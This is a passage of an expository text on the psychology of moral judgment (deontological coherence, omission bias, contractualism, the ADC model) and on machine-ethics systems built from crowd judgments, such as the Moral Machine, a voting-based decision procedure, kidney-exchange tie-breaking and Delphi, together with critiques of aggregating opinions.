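Holyoak and Powell's evidence that people are reluctant to do harm even when the numbers are equal comes from a brain-scanning study, *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments* (Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues, 2006). The study gave 24 people a set of short stories. In one, a machine holds six people. If you do nothing, it will shoot the three on the left, but if you press a button, it will shoot the three on the right instead. In stories like this, where acting would harm one group to save another of the same size, participants said they would act only about 9% of the time.

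Perhaps participants saw no reason to act when the result was equally bad either way. But in three of four matching stories about possessions, 54% said they would act. Only 8% said so in the fourth, and since there was just one story of each type, it's hard to know why. When acting would harm some people but save more, participants were willing to act about 31% of the time, compared with about 88% for possessions. So the number of people saved made a difference, as it should if duties have weights, but not enough to persuade most participants.

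The framework also implies that the reluctance should depend on people's roles. A passer-by has a strong duty not to harm a stranger but only a weak duty to help him. A doctor or a parent also has a strong duty to help, so letting harm happen should seem nearly as bad as causing it. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) tested this in three experiments, with stories about friends and strangers, and about superiors and equals. For example, participants thought it worse to tell a lie than to withhold the truth on purpose, and the difference was smaller when the person's role carried more responsibility. Holyoak and Powell say the difference was eliminated for people with a duty of care, but Haidt and Baron's summary supports only the claim that it was smaller.

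### Evidence for mutual adjustment

The classic demonstration of mutual adjustment is a 1999 experiment by Holyoak and Dan Simon. Students first rated a number of general points, such as whether an electronic bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone, and their opinions on different points were largely unrelated. They then judged a libel case in which a company sued an investor who had posted a damaging message about it on such a bulletin board. The students disagreed over the verdict, but those on each side now saw nearly all the points as supporting their verdict. Holyoak and Simon call this a coherence shift. It began before the students announced a decision, so they weren't just defending a verdict they had already given.

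The idea has other roots in psychology. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto compare it to cognitive dissonance theory, which became prominent through experiments in which people's behaviour changed their attitudes. Liu and Ditto also tested the idea on moral questions and found that the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This correlation could arise simply because people condemn acts they expect to go badly. But Liu and Ditto also had participants read essays that discussed whether capital punishment is wrong in itself but not what effects it has. Reading them changed participants' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

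This complicates Berker's objection that participants in Greene's research who doubted the plan may have been judging a different situation. If Holyoak and Powell are right, some of those participants may have come to doubt the plan because they disapproved of it.

Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found a similar effect on estimates of damage. Participants read about identical harms, caused either intentionally or by accident, and estimated the cost. They gave higher figures for the intentional harm, even when they could earn money by being accurate. A duty not to harm people deliberately may explain why the intentional harm is more blameworthy, but intent doesn't change the cost of the damage. This is one of the few findings here that everyone can call a mistake, because the correct cost can be calculated.

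Holyoak and Powell explain order effects in the same way. People who have just considered the footbridge case are less willing to throw the switch, but considering the switch case first does much less to make them willing to push. The footbridge case could bring to mind a strong duty not to kill, which then carries over to the switch case. The reverse effect would be weaker if the duty in the footbridge case is too strong for the earlier verdict to shift. Psychologists already knew about this pattern, so explaining it is a weak test of the account.

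The adjustment doesn't always reach every belief. Elqayam and colleagues found that facts which lowered the utilitarian ratings often left the deontological ones unchanged. Holyoak and Powell could reply that some links are weak. The main problem with their proposal is that they could explain almost any pattern of answers afterwards in this way, because they don't state in advance which duties people recognise, how much each weighs or how strong the links are. They admit that their proposal is a framework and not yet a theory that experiments could refute. A researcher could make it testable by measuring each participant's duties and beliefs separately, building a network from those numbers, and predicting which beliefs will change when the person faces a new case.

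### A bias or a principle?

Holyoak and Powell think people are reluctant to cause harm because they accept a duty not to. Baron describes much the same behaviour as a preference for "harmful omissions" over "less harmful acts", and calls it a bias.

The two sides agree that the pattern exists. In one story from a 1991 study by Baron and his colleagues, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Participants tended to think worse of him if he recommended it. *Omission bias*, a later replication with 313 people, found that those who read about a harmful act rated it as more immoral than others rated the matching omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the act would give the harsher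 rating about 63% of the time.

The trades of equal numbers of lives are an awkward example for Baron. Since the outcomes are equally bad, a utilitarian has no objection to doing nothing, so never pressing the button was not a mistake by that standard. Participants were mistaken only if they thought pressing it was wrong, as they did in about 70% of the answers. A deontologist would consider those answers correct.

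It is unclear whether other evidence could show which description is right. The research abstract quoted in *explanations of deontological responses to moral dilemmas* attributes such refusals to poor thinking, and cites the fact that people also prefer harmful omissions in nonmoral choices. But in the stories about possessions, most participants were willing to burn two acres of their own wildflowers to save five. This suggests that people aren't reluctant to act in general, though the evidence is limited because there were so few stories and participants. Even if they were, the same preference could be a mistake when only your own property is at stake and a reasonable response to someone else's rights.

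Another approach is to ask people why they judge as they do. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) compared people's judgments with the reasons they gave. People often cited the difference between acts and omissions, and between harm with and without physical contact. They had much more trouble citing the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, although that difference also affected their judgments. Many people therefore regard the difference between acts and omissions as a good reason for their judgments, as Baron acknowledges. Their preference for omissions isn't just a slip they would disown if they noticed it.

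Cushman and Young (2011) argue that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions mainly because they see acts as causing the harm to a greater degree. If so, the moral judgment may rest on how we ordinarily think about causes rather than on a rule about acts and omissions. *The omission strategy* offers a different explanation for people's own choices. We know that others will blame us more for poisoning someone than for withholding the antidote, so we choose the omission to protect ourselves. This explanation is incomplete because it assumes that other people judge acts more harshly, which also needs explaining.

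These explanations matter to Holyoak and Powell because if people refuse to push only out of fear of blame, "duty" is the wrong word for what moves them, even as a description. The brain-scanning study raises a similar worry. When acting would save more people than it harmed, participants were willing to act about 43% of the time if the story was in plain language and about 19% if it was in dramatic language. Dramatic wording shouldn't make a duty not to kill weigh more. Holyoak and Powell could reply that vivid writing draws attention to the duty, which would be a fact about how people apply the principle and not a reason to think it is false.

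Researchers sometimes dispute even the labels that separate these explanations. In the CNI model, a general preference for inaction is an alternative to following a norm. *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a critique of the model, argues that a bias towards harmful inaction is instead one reason why people give deontological answers. Experiments in which a norm sometimes requires people to act can help distinguish a principle against causing harm from a reluctance to get involved.

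These experiments can't show whether the principle is correct. Take Haidt and Baron's findings about roles. Haidt and Baron suggest that when people judge someone with a lot of responsibility, they focus on outcomes, as a consequentialist would. Holyoak and Powell suggest that people think the person has broken an extra duty. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by holding the outcome constant and varying whether the person had promised to help. But even if the results supported Holyoak and Powell, Baron could accept that people believe in such duties and still think that they would do better without them.

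### What people would agree to

Besides duties and consequences, researchers can draw on contractualism, which holds that morality consists of what rational people would agree to for their mutual benefit. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux 2025) reviews attempts to describe ordinary moral judgment in these terms. The most ambitious is the resource-rational contractualism of Sydney Levine and colleagues. They propose that people with conflicting interests would ideally negotiate about everything, but because nobody has time for that, we use shortcuts. When little is at stake, we follow a rule, such as not touching other people's property. When more is at stake, we may imagine what everyone would agree to. On this view, deontological rules and utilitarian calculations are both ways to approximate a negotiation with less effort.

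In one of Levine's experiments, a stranger offers a man a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is away and can't be asked. Many participants thought he could accept if the money was enough to compensate the neighbour. They were more willing to allow it if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed. They also thought it better to pay the neighbour than to give the money to charity or to another person whose property someone had damaged. A utilitarian would presumably send the money wherever it did the most good, and a simple rule about property would forbid the painting however much the stranger offered.

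A follow-up by Trujillo and colleagues varied the stakes. Their model suggested that about a third of participants always followed the rule, a third always reasoned about an imagined agreement, and a third switched from the rule to the imagined agreement as the stakes rose. Levine's theory predicts the switching but offers less of an explanation for why the other two-thirds don't switch.

Another form of contractualist reasoning is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Levine and colleagues described a lake where a new type of hook catches more fish. If a few people use it, they benefit and nobody suffers, but if too many do, the fish population collapses. Participants thought it less acceptable for one person to use the hook when many others wanted to. The effect depended on the existence of a threshold at which the fish would run out. One hook does no harm when nobody else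 uses one, so a person who looked only at its actual effects wouldn't object. The judgments of children aged 4 to 11 were also sensitive to how many others wanted to use the hook.

Contractualism also makes a more surprising prediction. People with better alternatives can usually get more out of a negotiation. Suppose Ann and Ben can share £100 if they agree on a split, but without an agreement Ann gets £40 from someone else and Ben gets nothing. A standard solution, proposed by John Nash, maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. If Ann takes £x, her gain is x − 40 and Ben's is 100 − x. The product is greatest when the two gains are equal, so Ann gets £70 and Ben gets £30.

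If people's moral judgments imitate negotiations, they should favour the person with more bargaining power. Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman tested this with 12 stories about everyday conflicts, such as which of two colleagues sharing a taxi should be dropped off first. They varied how much each person stood to gain or what would happen if the two didn't agree. In five experiments, participants found it more acceptable for the person with more bargaining power to refuse an unpleasant task or ask the other to do it. Neither a simple rule nor a concern for total welfare obviously predicts this.

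Le Pargneux is fairly cautious about the evidence as a whole. It isn't clear whether people imagine offers and counter-offers or just think of an arrangement that would suit everyone. It is also unclear how well contractualism applies outside bargaining and the division of resources. The six people in the footbridge case can't all gain from the push once each knows which of them he is, so there may be no mutually beneficial agreement to imagine. And some real agreements, such as those made under threat, strike people as unjust.

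Leda Cosmides and John Tooby also disagree with Cheng and Holyoak about why some card puzzles are easy. Cosmides and Tooby think we solve the beer version because we evolved to spot cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. But people do equally well with the rule that anyone who clears up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves, and clearing up blood is not a benefit. Cheng and Holyoak's broader idea of permission covers both rules, whereas Cosmides and Tooby need a separate explanation for precautions.

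### Agents, deeds and consequences

The agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model takes a concept from each of three ethical theories. According to the model, people quickly judge an agent's character and intentions (from virtue ethics), the deed (from deontology) and the consequences (from consequentialism), then combine the three judgments. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested the model with two stories.

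In the first story, a doctor tells a man that he may have syphilis. The man has been either loyal or unfaithful to his wife, and he either tells her the truth about the suspicion or lies. It then turns out either that he is healthy or that he and his wife are both ill. In the second story, an armed thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect the passengers or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief down or cripples him with a blow, and everyone else is then either saved or killed. Each story had eight versions. In the first experiment, 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people rated one version of each story. They said how acceptable the man's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

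| Change from bad to good | Syphilis, experiment 1 | Syphilis, experiment 2 | Hijacking, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | +1.9 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Deed | +4.4 | +4.2 | +1.5 |
| Consequences | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

All three components affected the ratings in both stories. The deed mattered most in the syphilis story and the consequences mattered most in the hijacking. Dubljević and colleagues think this is because more was at stake on the plane. Another possible reason is that the man's lie doesn't affect whether he or his wife is ill, whereas the instructor's choice causes the deaths on the plane. It would be reasonable to hold people responsible only for outcomes their actions cause. To find out which explanation is right, one could vary only the number of lives at stake in a single story.

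The components also combine less regularly than the model's formulas suggest. According to one formula, people judge a bad deed positively if the agent and the consequences are good. This held for the hijacking, where the well-meaning instructor who crippled the thief and saved everyone scored about 8.3. But in the syphilis story, the loyal husband who lied and turned out to be healthy scored only about 4.0 in the first experiment and 4.3 in the second, well below the midpoint of the scale. Honesty also improved ratings more in that story if the husband had been loyal, whereas in the hijacking there was no similar boost for a well-meaning instructor. Like Holyoak and Powell, Dubljević and colleagues list the things that matter but can't yet predict how much each will matter.

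The finding about character is the most distinctive. Participants who had learned that the man had been unfaithful rated what he did about two points lower, even though his past fidelity has no bearing on whether he should tell his wife the truth now. A psychologist looking only for the effects of duties and consequences might have treated that difference as noise.

### Telling the vocabularies apart

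The story of the neighbour's house could test all three accounts at once. If contractualism is right, people should care whether the payment goes to the neighbour and whether he would have agreed. If the ADC model is right, they should also be more lenient towards a man who wants the money for a good cause than towards a greedy one, even if the neighbour gets the same compensation. If Holyoak and Powell are right, people who decide that the man may paint the house should then believe more firmly than before that the neighbour doesn't much mind its colour, although they have learned nothing new about him.

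All three predictions could turn out to be true, because the accounts address somewhat different questions. The ADC model lists what people consider, Levine's contractualism explains why they would consider it, and deontological coherence describes how they use it to reach a verdict. Holyoak and Powell could add an imagined agreement to their network as another weighted idea, which would make their framework more complete but even harder to refute.

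An ethical theory can therefore be a useful source of hypotheses even if it is false. Le Pargneux thinks a theory that has appealed to people for centuries probably reflects something about how they think, because philosophers partly fit their theories to intuitions. Fitting theories to intuitions makes them better descriptions of moral thinking, though worse standards for it.

### Does a vocabulary bring a standard with it?

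Some terms do imply an evaluation. Schaich Borg and colleagues state that no empirical study can determine which moral theory is correct, and that they use the theories only as tools. But they also refer to earlier findings of "omission bias" and "intention bias". The evaluation is easy to remove. For omission bias, one can say that people judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, without losing any of the finding. Cushman and colleagues avoided a similar problem with the word "principle", which sounds like praise, by using it for any single factor that reliably changes people's judgments, whatever the mechanism.

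*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023), co-written by a former collaborator of Holyoak's, treats coherence-based reasoning as a source of bias. "Coherence" suggests that people are making good sense of a difficult case, while "bias" suggests that they are fooling themselves, but neither label is enough to show which they are doing. When people inflate a repair bill because the damage was deliberate, "bias" is a fair word. When someone gives more weight to a duty after thinking about a hard case, we would need a view about that duty before we could call the change a bias.

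Contractualism is the most difficult case, because its standard is part of the explanation. Levine and colleagues describe many of our moral habits as "resource-rational approximations of a contractualist ideal". Without the ideal, we could not explain why people would switch to more careful reasoning when more is at stake, because there would be nothing for them to get closer to. A psychologist can still use the ideal in an explanation without endorsing it. An engineer might work out that a thermostat keeps a room close to 20 degrees, and judge how accurately it does so, without thinking that 20 degrees is the right temperature for the room. Similarly, Levine and colleagues could be right that our moral judgments approximate a contractualist ideal without having shown that they ought to.

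How close people's judgments come to a fair agreement depends on which contractualist standard is used. In the research on bargaining power, participants gave an advantage to the person who could more easily walk away, as the theory predicts, and that brings their judgments closer to what real negotiators would settle on. Rawls was also a contractualist, but he wanted people to choose principles without knowing their own position in society, so that nobody could exploit a stronger position. The same judgments are further from his ideal.

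## Machines built from surveys and collections of moral judgments

Engineers can let a machine act on a model's predictions of people's moral judgments. From about 2017, researchers built systems like this for self-driving cars, kidney transplants and everyday questions of right and wrong. Some of them started from much the same premise as Holyoak and Powell, that nobody has settled which ethical theory is correct. Unlike Holyoak and Powell, they concluded that if no theory could guide a machine, people's pooled opinions might.

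### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of such opinions comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and their colleagues launched in 2016. The site also supplied the trolley answers from 42 countries. Its main game shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The software picks the victims from 20 kinds of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. They can be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. The site had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time the main results came out in 2018, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022).

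Because the software varied the characters at random, the researchers could estimate how much each attribute mattered by comparing how often visitors spared characters with and without it. Market researchers use the same method, called conjoint analysis, to find out which product features buyers care about. The effect for age was 0.49, meaning that visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. When a dilemma set the young against the old, visitors therefore saved the young about three times out of four.

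Visitors' strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. However, they were slightly less inclined to spare a criminal than a dog. They also tended to favour people who were crossing legally and people of high social status and, less strongly, fit people and women.

Awad and his colleagues also grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia. In the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America, people had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and fit people. Participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

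### From a survey to a vote

All of this describes what visitors to a website preferred. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the same data to build a decision procedure. It has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons between pairs of outcomes. The team had about 18.3 million of them, from 1.3 million visitors.
2. Estimate a set of weights for each visitor, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of people or whether they are crossing legally. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up gives the outcome a score. The model allows for some randomness, so a visitor who scores one outcome a full point above another will choose it about 84% of the time.
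3. Average the weights of all the visitors.
4. In an emergency, score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest.

The system averages the models in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run a million of them. But averaging can change the result. Suppose there are only three voters and two features, and the car can spare either two jaywalkers or one person crossing legally.

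| Voter | Weight per person | Weight for crossing legally | Score for sparing the two jaywalkers | Score for sparing the lawful pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Farah | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 1.33 | 4 | 3.33 |

Dina and Ed would both save the lawful pedestrian, so that choice would win a simple majority vote. The system saves the jaywalkers instead because Farah's weights are so large. The weights partly reflect how strongly a person feels, which might seem a fair reason to give that person more influence. They also reflect how predictable a person's answers are, so someone who rigidly follows one rule can count for more than someone who finds the cases difficult.

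Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often the averaging matters by comparing their system with a fuller vote based on the individual models. The two picked the same winner in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This "accuracy", as the team calls it, measures only how well the averaged model reproduces the fuller vote. The team could not check whether the individual models were right, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on new cases. Each visitor had made only about 14 comparisons, and in a simulation with artificial voters, even 30 comparisons each led to the right winner only 84% of the time. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) offers a partial remedy. It assumes that people in the same group have similar weights and uses the group's answers to fill in what an individual's few answers leave open.

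Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, but the system seems to avoid this problem. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once they have averaged the weights, nearly all the common voting rules would choose the outcome with the highest score. The result holds because averaging replaces a divided population with one set of opinions and some random variation around it. If half the voters care only about the number of lives saved and the other half only about the law, the average voter cares about both, even though no real voter does. The team suggests keeping several typical voters instead of one, but the proof would then no longer apply.

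*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows that averaging can also underrepresent minorities. In a population with two groups that disagree, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputes, even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose 70% of voters care only about numbers, 30% care equally strongly but only about the law, and the disputed cases vary evenly along both features. The minority wins only when the legal difference between the options is more than 7/3 as large as the difference in numbers, which happens in about 26% of disputes. If people exaggerate their answers to get their way, the minority can lose every time.

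The voting system was a proof of concept, meant only for emergencies in which every technical solution had failed and the law gave no answer. Some of the preferences it learned would now be illegal to build into a car in Germany, where a 2021 law bars self-driving cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics. Researchers still use the Moral Machine data, partly to compare human answers with those of language models.

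Noothigattu and some of his colleagues also helped apply the method to a more practical problem. A charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, has to decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. The participants were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the problem well and were affected by the decisions. They compared organisations that could receive a donation, and many of them answered as many as 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

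### Who gets the kidney

A survey can also have a much smaller role in the final decision. Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors, and a computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, so the computer needs a way to choose between them.

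For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and her colleagues first asked people which facts about a patient it would be acceptable to consider when allocating kidneys. They then described eight types of patient, who were either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared these types.

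Freedman's team turned these comparisons into a weight for each type of patient. The chance that a random person prefers type A to type B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. So if 90% of people would give a kidney to the 30-year-old before the 70-year-old, the younger patient's weight is nine times the older patient's.

The ratio measures how many people agree, not how much they think is at stake, so it does not show that the younger patient's transplant is worth nine times as much. Noothigattu and colleagues point this out and consider it the main limitation of the study. If everyone thought that a 30-year-old should come slightly ahead of a 31-year-old, the ratio between their weights would be infinite.

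The algorithm therefore uses the weights only to break ties. Suppose each younger patient has a weight of 9 and each older patient a weight of 1, and there are three possible plans. The first would treat two younger patients, the second one younger and two older patients, and the third three older patients. An algorithm that only maximised the total weight would choose the first plan, which scores 18, and one fewer person would get a kidney. Freedman's algorithm rules out the first plan because it allows only two transplants. It then chooses the second plan, which scores 11, over the third, which scores 3.

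In simulations, using the weights changed which patients got kidneys, but their exact values made little difference as long as the types of patient stayed in the same order. The survey still matters a great deal to a patient who loses a tie. But the most important rule, that more transplants are better, came from the designers rather than the survey comparisons, and it limits how much harm a mistaken weight can do.

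Later work examines the judgments themselves more closely. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) replaces the single set of weights with a range of sets that reflects how people differ, and picks from the range at random during matching. This gives minority views some influence, but a patient's chances then depend partly on whose values the computer draws. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) studies whether people's preferences about kidney patients stay the same over time. If they change, a weight based on one session may not represent even the person who supplied it.

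### Delphi

Decisions about cars and kidneys involve a short list of features that a designer can choose in advance. Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, had a much broader scope. Anyone could type in a short description of an action, and Delphi would reply with a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built Delphi from a language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. They trained the model further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their set of 1.7 million examples of moral judgments. The examples came from existing collections, which had taken many of their situations from online forums such as Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" and had paid crowd workers to judge them. Fewer than 1.7 million of these judgments are independent, because the team put many of them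 into several forms. For example, it turned statements into questions and reversed rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to create false statements for Delphi to reject.

Delphi was often good at taking context into account. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labeled ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but not if the two of you had just had a fight.

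Jiang and colleagues counted an answer as right if at least two of three crowd workers found it plausible. By this measure, Delphi was right 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, was right 60.2% of the time with no examples to guide it and 82.8% with 30. On a stricter test, in which Delphi had to sort actions into good, bad and neutral, it matched the original label 80.4% of the time. The figure rises to 93.5% when good and neutral count as the same, so most of the errors were confusions between those two.

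A system with a high average score can still make strange mistakes. Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated genocide as wrong but genocide "if it creates jobs" as acceptable. It also rated eating with your left hand in India as acceptable, though many people there consider this unclean. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for your children as okay, and as wasteful only at $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist and sexist answers, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

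The team tested for prejudice more systematically with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups, such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people "should have" a right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been about facts, since many people lack rights they ought to have. The team then paid people to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public, many about race, gender or other identities. A version also trained on the corrected answers disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements.

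Delphi's creators continued to develop the project, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Sydney Levine, whose work on contractualism the previous section described, had joined the team by then. Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, since people can put the same questions to far more capable general-purpose chatbots. But when a chatbot outputs "that would be wrong", the same question arises as with Delphi about what kind of claim this is.

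### Can a verdict be a description?

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is descriptive and that they want to model only claims such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", not "abandoning babies is bad" itself. They don't endorse the judgments in their data, and they warn users not to treat Delphi as a moral authority.

Jiang and colleagues also admit to using two prescriptive standards, majority votes and human rights, when they test Delphi. The majority vote fits their aim, because if Delphi is supposed to describe common opinion, it should match what most people say. But if most of the crowd workers had been prejudiced against homeless people, an accurate description of their views would have failed the human rights test. They accept this, and note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. They also retrained Delphi to do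 better on questions about identity, which made it a somewhat less neutral record of what people had said. This was probably the right thing to do with a program that talks to the public, but it is hard to justify without a view about which opinions are wrong.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues reject the descriptive claim altogether. They argue that a moral judgment is about how things ought to be, so a system that produces moral judgments is normative whatever its makers intend. In the later version of their critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they add that the Delphi team calls its data a "moral textbook" for machines, and that a descriptive model wouldn't need a textbook or make decisions.

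Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views in many countries since 1981. Nobody thinks the social scientists who run it are telling people to adopt the most common view. Concluding what people should do from Delphi's predictions would require a further argument, which the team says it isn't making.

The comparison works for some uses of Delphi but not for others. The output "most American crowd workers would call this rude" would be a prediction, and Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that even this is a moral judgment. But the answer "it's rude" leaves out whose opinions it reflects, which a survey report would include. A disclaimer elsewhere on the page helps a little, though people who ask whether they should do something will naturally take "you shouldn't" as advice.

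The reply is weakest when another machine uses the output. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues connected Delphi to a program that writes stories. The program proposed five next sentences, and the software kept the one that Delphi rated as most morally acceptable. Nobody was reading Delphi's output as a survey. Its prediction of what people would approve of determined the next sentence, just as the average weights determined the choice in the voting system for cars. Whether a predictor is normative therefore depends mainly on what people connect it to. Once it controls a decision, it makes no difference to those affected that its maker meant it only to describe moral opinion.

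### What averaging can and can't do

Talat and colleagues also object to combining conflicting judgments. Data describing a population should include the disagreement you expect to find there, but if you want a single set of verdicts, that disagreement may make the verdicts contradict each other.

This can happen even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose Dina, Ed and Farah consider whether to tell a friend that her bad haircut looks good.

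| Person | Is lying always wrong? | Would this be a lie? | Would it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ed | Yes | No, just politeness | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three has a coherent view, but on each question a majority thinks, respectively, that lying is always wrong, that this would be a lie, and that it wouldn't be wrong. A machine that learned the most common answer to each question would learn all three answers, which contradict each other. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Delphi's inconsistency about drums is a different problem, which probably comes from how the model learned and not from people disagreeing about 12:30.

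Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium also start with inconsistent judgments. This is a good defence of collecting conflicting judgments, but not of Delphi's answers. Rawls's method requires revising the initial judgments, which the team concedes Delphi doesn't do.

The voting system for cars avoids this kind of contradiction. It scores every outcome with the same weights, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. But it does this by fitting everyone's views to a single formula, and the result may go against most of the voters, as it did with the jaywalkers.

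A more optimistic argument is that averaging brings us closer to the truth. Jiang and colleagues mention, without endorsing it, the idea that moral judgments could be like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average is often better than most individual guesses. Talat and colleagues discuss a similar contest to guess the weight of an ox, and reply that morality has no answer that anyone can check on a scale. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could say that an answer might exist even if we can't check it. But averaging only cancels out errors that point in different directions. If the jar has a false bottom, everyone will guess too high, and more guesses won't help. Shared prejudices are errors of this kind. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

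Talat and colleagues also worry about who is responsible for the verdicts. You can argue with a person who condemns you, and she may change her mind. The crowd workers behind Delphi never considered your case and have no control over what the program does with their answers, and the program can't be held responsible. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part in a debate. They would prefer machines with safety features, like seat belts in a car, to machines that make moral judgments. This seems sensible where possible, but it wouldn't help with Freedman's kidney exchange, where the computer has to choose between patients.

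### Bad samples, bad cases and a bad inference

Critics of these systems often run together several faults that have different remedies.

One concern is that the wrong people answered. Young, educated men were overrepresented among the Moral Machine's volunteers. In the collections behind Delphi that recorded who the crowd workers were, most were white Americans. The 289 people who ranked kidney patients were online workers, not patients or doctors. Researchers can fix much of this by recruiting more carefully or giving underrepresented groups more weight. But they also have to decide whom the sample should represent, which statistics can't settle. For the food charity, it seemed right to ask the people involved, whereas the rules for cars affect everyone who crosses a road.

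Another fault is that people answered questions unlike the ones a machine will face. A car would have no information showing that the person in front of it is an executive, or that swerving is certain to kill exactly three people. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. Delphi's situations were often only a few words long. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a dilemma in virtual reality instead of reading it, and Bostyn's experiment with the mice also suggests that answers to a written dilemma can differ from what people do. Researchers could address this by describing realistic cases in more detail or by studying what people do. The kidney study does better on this point than the others because exchanges do have to choose between patients, even if real patients differ in more than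 three ways.

Suppose researchers fixed both faults by questioning a perfect sample of the population about perfectly realistic cases, and their machine predicted every answer. They would know exactly what people approve of, but because of Hume's gap they still could not infer from this what is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* makes this objection to judging a machine by its distance from the survey average, since doing so uses survey data as a substitute for moral facts. For example, a better survey might show that the visitors' preference for people of high status is weaker or stronger than it seemed, but we could not infer from either result whether an executive's life should count for more than a homeless person's.

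Whether a survey represents public opinion and whether its answers are morally right are separate questions. A survey of British abolitionists in 1790 would have misrepresented British opinion, but its answers about slavery would have been right.

The voting system picks the option with the highest "utility", but this is just a score that helps to predict people's choices, whereas for a utilitarian, utility means well-being. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that people may choose for reasons unrelated to total well-being, so maximising the score need not be utilitarian. It also notes that leaving race and ethnicity out of the system is an ethical choice. Most people would agree with it, but it means that the designers had already decided that some preferences shouldn't count, whatever a survey might have found.

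The most promising defence of these systems is that when people disagree and something has to be done, a vote can be a fair way to decide, even if the majority is wrong. Those who lose can accept the result without thinking that it is correct. But this defence is itself a moral argument, and it makes the first two faults more serious. A fair vote requires that the people affected can take part, that they know what they are voting on, and that some rights are not up for a vote. 412 Food Rescue came fairly close to meeting the first two conditions. Visitors to the Moral Machine had come to try out some dilemmas, and a later team counted their answers as votes.

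## Testing language models against people and against theories

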